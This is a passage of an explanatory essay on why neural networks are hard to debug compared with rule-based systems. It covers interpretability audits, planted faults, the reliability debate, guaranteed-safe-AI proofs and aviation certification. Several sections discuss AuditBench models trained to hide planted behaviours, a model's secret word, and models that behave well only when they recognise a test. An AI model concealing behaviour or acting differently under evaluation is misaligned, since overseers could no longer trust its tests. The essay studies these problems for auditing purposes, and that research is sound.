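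Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the mistake appeared in only one of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. An investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2.

The researchers collected well over a thousand such experiments on each of two models and used them to test tools for looking inside a model. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Three tools that had helped in auditing games did not improve its predictions: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. The result was the same with agents from three companies.

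The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. In the Gemma case, learning that the model was representing "maximum" and "a range of numbers" would not help much, because both are obvious from the code. A planted fault is often easier to spot. For example, a model's secret word may be active inside it when nothing in the conversation mentions that word.

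The test left out some of the most useful things engineers can do with access to a network. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Changing the prompt could also reveal the causes of the behaviours. Internal tools may matter more when no prompt change can reveal the cause, for example when engineers want to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

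There are few public cases in which internal analysis explained a fault that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report some in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. They traced this to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another, a model kept giving a wrong answer even though its reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with the wrong answer during training.

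These findings are useful for debugging because they point to training examples that engineers can correct. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that people might have thought of the causes anyway. They described each behaviour to two older AI models and asked for five possible explanations. For the Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1 had the right cause among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 in six. Someone still has to check which guess is right, though. In describing the case, Karvonen and colleagues don't say whether anyone then repaired the training data and removed the fault.

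### How realistic planted faults are

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know the right answer and can score each attempt to find it. But the way they plant a fault affects the score. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on models with planted faults.

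Some planted faults are also too weak to make a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with one of the other six, the reason may be the weakness of the fault rather than the auditing tool.

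Other models make the task too easy because their output describes their fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, across a set of models with planted medical biases, between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditor found it by questioning the model.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones in some ways and harder in others. A short burst of training on one behaviour can leave obvious traces inside a model. But AuditBench's models were also trained to hide their behaviour, whereas anyone who asks the right question can see an ordinary fault, like Gemma's mistake about the random numbers.

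### Comparing rules and networks directly

No published study seems to have asked the same people to debug a rule-based system and a neural network that do the same job. Zhong and colleagues' decision trees would be a good starting point, since a program can apply a tree directly and a network can learn to give nearly the same answers. Researchers could change a tree's risk threshold from 70 to 40, train another network on the altered tree's answers, and give that tree and the new network to debuggers with the same list of wrong answers.

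The study would need trees of several sizes. A person can easily read 15 tests, but a full tree with ten tests on every path has 1,023. If the advantage of the written rules shrinks as the trees grow, that would support the claim that large symbol systems are just as hard to debug. A third version, with every name in the tree replaced by a random string, would show how much of the advantage comes from the labels.

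Debuggers should also have to repair the fault, because finding it may not be enough. Rachum and colleagues have designed, but not yet run, a benchmark that tests explanation methods by having an AI agent use them to repair programs that learn by trial and error. The agent's score depends on how well the repaired program performs. One of the planted faults is a single wrong number. In a game where the program can collect a large treasure worth 10 or a small one worth 1, each step of delay should multiply a reward's value by 0.99, but the faulty program uses 0.3. A large treasure five steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.02, while a small one a step away is worth 0.3, so the program chooses the small one.

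Two comparisons show how much the explanation contributed, one with an agent that has no explanation method and one with an agent that the researchers have told what is wrong. A study of rules and networks could use both. It should also recheck cases the system got right before the repair, since a network may get some of them wrong afterward.

A study comparing how well people debug rules and networks would need enough participants. If 60% of people could find a fault in the rules and 40% could find it in the network, researchers would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By comparison, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which graduate students marked misleading concepts in image classifiers. Using AI agents as the debuggers makes larger studies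 much cheaper, but Rachum and colleagues warn that an explanation that helps an AI agent may not help a person as much.

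## What the difficulty has been taken to show about reliability

Most people who point out that neural networks are hard to debug are worried mainly about whether anyone should rely on a system whose faults nobody can find, rather than about engineers' time. Some conclude that people should use readable systems instead, at least where mistakes do serious harm. Others want to combine networks with symbolic systems or proofs, to learn to interpret networks before they become much more capable, or to stop building large ones.

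### McCarthy's warning

The AI researcher Walid Saba writes in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, that John McCarthy said several times that people who built AI by empirical methods, such as neural networks, might succeed but would not understand how their systems worked. Saba calls this an amazing prediction.

Saba cites an article McCarthy published in 2007. The warning doesn't appear in McCarthy's earlier text with the same title, *From Here to Human-Level AI*. There McCarthy describes two routes, imitating the human mind and studying the problems the world poses, and says each should eventually succeed. McCarthy's slides for a Stanford lecture contain a milder version of the warning. If the logical approach reached human-level AI, McCarthy (2004) wrote, people would have learned how to represent the information an agent needs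 to achieve its goals, whereas a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding".

McCarthy was talking about a scientific theory of how to represent knowledge, so his remark is little evidence about whether a learned system would be reliable. He also allowed that such a system could work very well, which Saba's own argument does not. Saba reasons that a network can't explain why 3 × (5 + 2) is 21 because it doesn't understand addition and multiplication, and that it will therefore always fail on problems unlike its training examples and never reason at a high level.

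That prediction was wrong. Nguyen notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems but have also made mistakes as basic as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This unevenness is a better reason for caution than Saba's. We can safely assume that a person who solves research problems can compare two decimals, but the same assumption about a network may be false.

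Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that even if people could build AI without knowing how it works, they could not predict that it would do anything good. This is too strong for ordinary systems, because engineers can predict a good deal about their behavior from tests. It is more plausible for a system that will face situations nobody has tested.

### The rejected mortgage

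Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2014 chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* gives a more practical argument. In its example, a bank uses a machine learning program to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the program is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

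Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to screen mortgage applications. The program is not given data on applicants' race, yet it rejects black applicants and accepts similarly qualified white ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, they say, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or once lived in, very poor areas. They conclude that AI programs that take over social functions should be open to inspection, predictable, and hard to manipulate.

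The example is a thought experiment, and its evidence of discrimination comes from testing. More testing could also reveal the cause. The auditor could resubmit each application with a different former address and see whether the answer changed, much as Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs in Gemma's code. But the auditor would first have to suspect the addresses, whereas anyone reading a small decision tree could see that it used them.

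Bostrom and Yudkowsky didn't think that readable code would be enough for more general systems. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, because that would have required playing as well as it did. They could only expect, with good reason, that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions. For an AI that works in many fields, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that engineers must verify what the system is trying to do, because they can't check its behaviour in every situation. Verifying this requires some way of looking inside the system, and is much harder than spotting that a decision tree uses addresses.

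### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, went further and argued that people should rarely need a black box for such decisions. The main premise is that readable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person, but three if-then rules learned from data were about equally accurate using only age and the number of past crimes.

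The short list is also easier to use correctly. If people get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime was, and a judge who can't see inside it may not know this. With the three rules, the judge could see the omission at once.

In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped much more, because the researchers found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, then corrected them and trained again.

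One compromise is to keep the network and extract readable rules from it. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, mentions this as a way to make networks more suitable for dangerous uses. Rudin objects that such an explanation is a second model that can't match the first everywhere. If it agrees with the network on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an engineer now has two models to troubleshoot. Even where the two agree, the explanation can rely on different factors from the network. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores and found that the model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race, because such programs use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

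*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The rule would probably exclude nearly all black boxes, because that is very hard to prove.

The argument is convincing for decisions like bail, but COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret, and COMPAS is secret. The premise about accuracy also holds only for some kinds of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, though some readability can be built in there too, and nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a novel. *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Bryon Aragam's more optimistic view that even the largest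 network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". The networks that OpenAI trained with few connections were an attempt at this, but they were less accurate than ordinary networks of the same size.

### Trust without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. London argued that a hospital should likewise choose a diagnostic program based on careful tests of its accuracy for a particular use, and that insisting on an explanation at the expense of accuracy could harm patients.

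Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had made a more general argument about computer simulations in 2018, starting from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of opacity. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) defines a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't survey the steps from input to output in time. This definition also covers systems without weights. A weather simulation that runs for a week is opaque even if every line of its code is clear, and so is a rule base that fires a million rules before it answers.

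Durán and Formanek argued that people can still be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can include checks of the program against mathematics and measurements, tests of whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, the record of similar programs, and expert judgement.

These arguments show that people can reasonably rely on something they don't understand, but not that they can easily fix it. If a drug that nobody understands harms a patient, the chemist who wants to improve it is in much the same position as an engineer with a faulty network. Relying on a network also takes more testing than relying on a drug. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so old trials still apply, but a retrained network is a new product that its makers have to test again.

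Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes reliable performance ("operational rigor") from scientific understanding ("epistemic rigor") and says that modern AI has much more of the first. In older sciences, understanding let people predict what would happen far from anything they had tested. For example, the same theory of gravity explains both a falling apple and the Moon's orbit. Deep learning has some dependable regularities, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power, but few theories that apply so broadly. A network's good record is therefore strong evidence of how it will handle similar cases, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle new ones.

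### Adding symbols to a network

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the solution is to combine networks with symbols in hybrids, often called neuro-symbolic systems. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), he argued that networks are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples but unreliable with unusual cases. Symbolic operations don't depend on resemblance, so a program that adds 2 to y can do so for any number, and a word processor can copy any paragraph. Marcus concluded that engineers should use hybrids where a single error could kill someone.

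His best evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. He also pointed out that hybrids of the two approaches were already common. Google's search engine learns spelling corrections from what users type, but it also corrects "cleopxjqco", which hardly anyone would have typed before, to "Cleopatra". Some of his other evidence is out of date because it came from GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

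A hybrid is easier to debug if the fault is in its symbolic part. One of Marcus's own examples shows the limit of this. A Tesla in self-driving mode came upon a person who was holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road, and it recognised neither the person nor the sign. Suppose the car had also had this rule:

- IF there is a stop sign ahead, THEN stop.

The rule is correct and easy to read, but it would not have applied, because the network that processes images of the road never detected a sign. An engineer could see from the record that the error was not in the rule, but would still have to fix the network, with all the usual difficulties.

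### Adding a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a stricter form of protection with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead put a limit on the probability of harm.

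This can work without anyone reading the weights. Imagine a network that decides each hour how much of a drug to give a patient:

- World model: half of the drug in the blood disappears every hour, and the new dose is then added.
- Specification: the level must never exceed 10 units.

Engineers add a simple program that reduces any dose above 5 units to 5. If the level is 10 or less, at most 5 remains after an hour and the dose adds at most 5, so the level is again at most 10. A patient who starts at 10 or less therefore never goes above 10, whatever dose the network outputs.

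A patient with weak kidneys might keep 70% of the drug each hour instead of half. From a level of 10, the next level can be 7 + 5 = 12, and with repeated full doses the level approaches 5/0.3, or about 16.7. The proof is valid, but its world model doesn't describe this patient.

A doctor can check the world model for a drug pump because it is only one line long. An AI that gives advice, writes software or runs a company would need a model that covers people, markets and other computers. If engineers wrote that model by hand, it would be larger than any rule base people have maintained. If a program learned it from data, it might be as hard to read as the network it was supposed to make safe. Somebody would also have to define harm precisely, which was a problem for the proofs about sycophancy discussed earlier. So the proposal is strongest for AI with a narrow job, which is also where ordinary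 verification has worked best.

### Learning to read networks in time

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that companies will go on building large networks, but he wants researchers to learn to interpret them before AI becomes much more powerful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he wrote that people are right to be alarmed that AI's own developers do not understand it, a situation he called "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). He argues that AI may soon be powerful enough to make hidden faults very dangerous, and that interpretability research has begun to work but will be ready in time only if more people work on it. He wanted interpretability to be able to detect most of a model's problems by 2027.

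Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West made a similar argument in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they think that even partial understanding can help to catch risks early, and that people don't need to understand every parameter. They worry that AI systems now help to design other AI systems, in cycles that can "outpace human understanding".

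This concern applies to symbol systems too. Clancey worked out what MYCIN's rules were for partly by asking the people who had written them. If an AI wrote a million rules, they might be readable, but there would be no human author to ask what they were for.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes an economic case for the same research. It cites a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders won't adopt AI systems that seem unreliable or unpredictable. Hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT, so adoption has not depended on interpretability so far. The warning may still hold for uses in which somebody has to take responsibility for the result, such as flying an aircraft.

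Critics of this programme doubt that knowledge of the parts will give guarantees about the whole. A small example from mathematics shows that a person can fully understand a set of rules without knowing what they will do in every case. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1, then repeat with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have tried every starting number up to 2⁷¹ and have always reached 1, but mathematicians worked for decades without proving that this must happen.

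Many programs, such as the dose limiter, have properties that are easy to prove, especially when their authors wrote them with proof in mind. Some critics therefore go too far when they conclude, as a general rule, that the only efficient way to predict what a complex system will do in some environment is to run it there. But gradient descent doesn't aim for weights that are easy to reason about. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems is more modest than a guarantee, and finding a fault by reading a network is useful even if other faults remain.

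### Whether a readable rival was ever possible

The most drastic conclusion is that people should stop developing large networks. In a 2025 debate on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI risk, one participant argued for this on the grounds that rule-based systems fell behind in the 1990s and have no prospect of catching up, and that the systems that do work are opaque, unpredictable and therefore unsafe. In this participant's view, the only choices left are a permanent worldwide halt or hoping that machines more powerful than people will treat people well. Another participant replied that if logic is safer, people could agree to use it even though it works less well.

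Opacity alone does not make a network unsafe, since an opaque spelling checker is harmless. The argument for a halt also requires that the network could do enormous damage and that neither testing nor interpretability is good enough to prevent it. Cammarata's findings about readable neurons are evidence against the assumption that large networks must stay opaque.

The debate was mainly about whether anyone could have avoided the problem. Yudkowsky had often complained of "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning the large tables of numbers that make up a network, and seemed to think that choosing them had been a mistake. But a generally intelligent system has to know a vast number of small facts, such as that tyres are usually black unless they are muddy. If people write all these facts down, the program becomes too long for anyone to grasp. If a program learns them instead, people no longer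 choose how it stores them, and even if it stores them as symbols, these would not automatically have readable names (see the label argument above).

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, defends matrices on three grounds:

- General intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units. Brains work this way, and decades of effort on other designs lost to networks within a few years.
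- Matrices are the easiest such systems to read. The units in a brain fire at different times, and it can be hard to measure even one connection. A network's weights are in a file that anyone can copy.
- The difficulty comes from what the network has learned. Any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent most of what people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever its design.

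The essay adds that whether something is inscrutable depends on who is looking at it. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of making sense of Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions, but Johannes Kepler used them to find the laws of planetary motion.

The evidence from brains is weaker than it looks, because evolution never selected for animals whose thoughts were easy to read. Brains therefore don't show what designers could achieve by aiming for readability. The failure of human attempts to do so is stronger evidence. In the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a critic suggested that networks do better only in "blind development", when the builders don't know how to solve the problem themselves. 1a3orn replied that intelligence is more or less the ability to cope with an unfamiliar domain.

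The third point has some mathematical support. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006 that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex, whether it uses rules or weights. But a complex program can still be readable, just as people can look up and correct an entry in a very long encyclopedia.

This leaves room for designs between a hand-written rule base and today's networks. A learning program could store what it learns in a format that its designers understand, even if it stored a billion concepts. Or engineers could keep a system's goals and its way of making decisions readable and leave only its knowledge of the world opaque. Some early AI safety researchers assumed that future systems would be divided this way. Language models aren't, because the same weights hold both their knowledge and their ways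 of reasoning. The claim that no such design could perform as well as today's networks remains a reasonable guess, since nobody has built one that does.

### Certifying software for aircraft

Aviation regulators have to settle these questions in practice, because they must approve an aircraft's software before it can carry passengers. They can't rely on testing alone, because the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. By the formula given earlier, showing this would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

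Regulators therefore also look at how developers made the software. Under the main standard, DO-178C, developers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements and write code to meet them. They record the links in both directions, so a reviewer can check which requirement a line of code serves. If it serves none, the developers must remove the line or justify it. For the most critical software, they must also show by testing that each condition in every decision can affect the result by itself.

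A neural network passes some of these checks too easily and can't pass others. The program that multiplies inputs by weights is short, and its developers can trace each line to a requirement. One test input may run nearly all of it, so perfect coverage would provide almost no information about the weights. Nobody can trace the weights to requirements. Even in the small trained exclusive-or network described earlier, no single weight served a requirement by itself.

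The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute that it calls learning assurance. Its guidance from March 2024 moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training:

| | Conventional software | Learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What developers specify | What the software must do | Also the exact conditions in which the system will operate |
| What they trace to the requirements | The code | The data used for training and testing |
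| What they must show | That tests have exercised the code | That the data cover the operating conditions and that the model works on data it wasn't trained on |

EASA also asks for monitoring in service and for explanations suited to the people who need them, such as a pilot during a flight or an investigator after an accident. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It excludes networks that keep learning in use, so the version in the aircraft is the one the developers tested.

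EASA's approach is close to Durán and Formanek's position, since it accepts evidence that the process is reliable where requirements can't be traced to individual weights. Limits on what the system may do partly make up for the missing trace. But requiring the data to cover the operating conditions works only if the developers have thought of all the conditions that matter, and they could easily miss one, such as a person holding a stop sign in the middle of a road.

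In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn this approach into formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The agency accepted comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.
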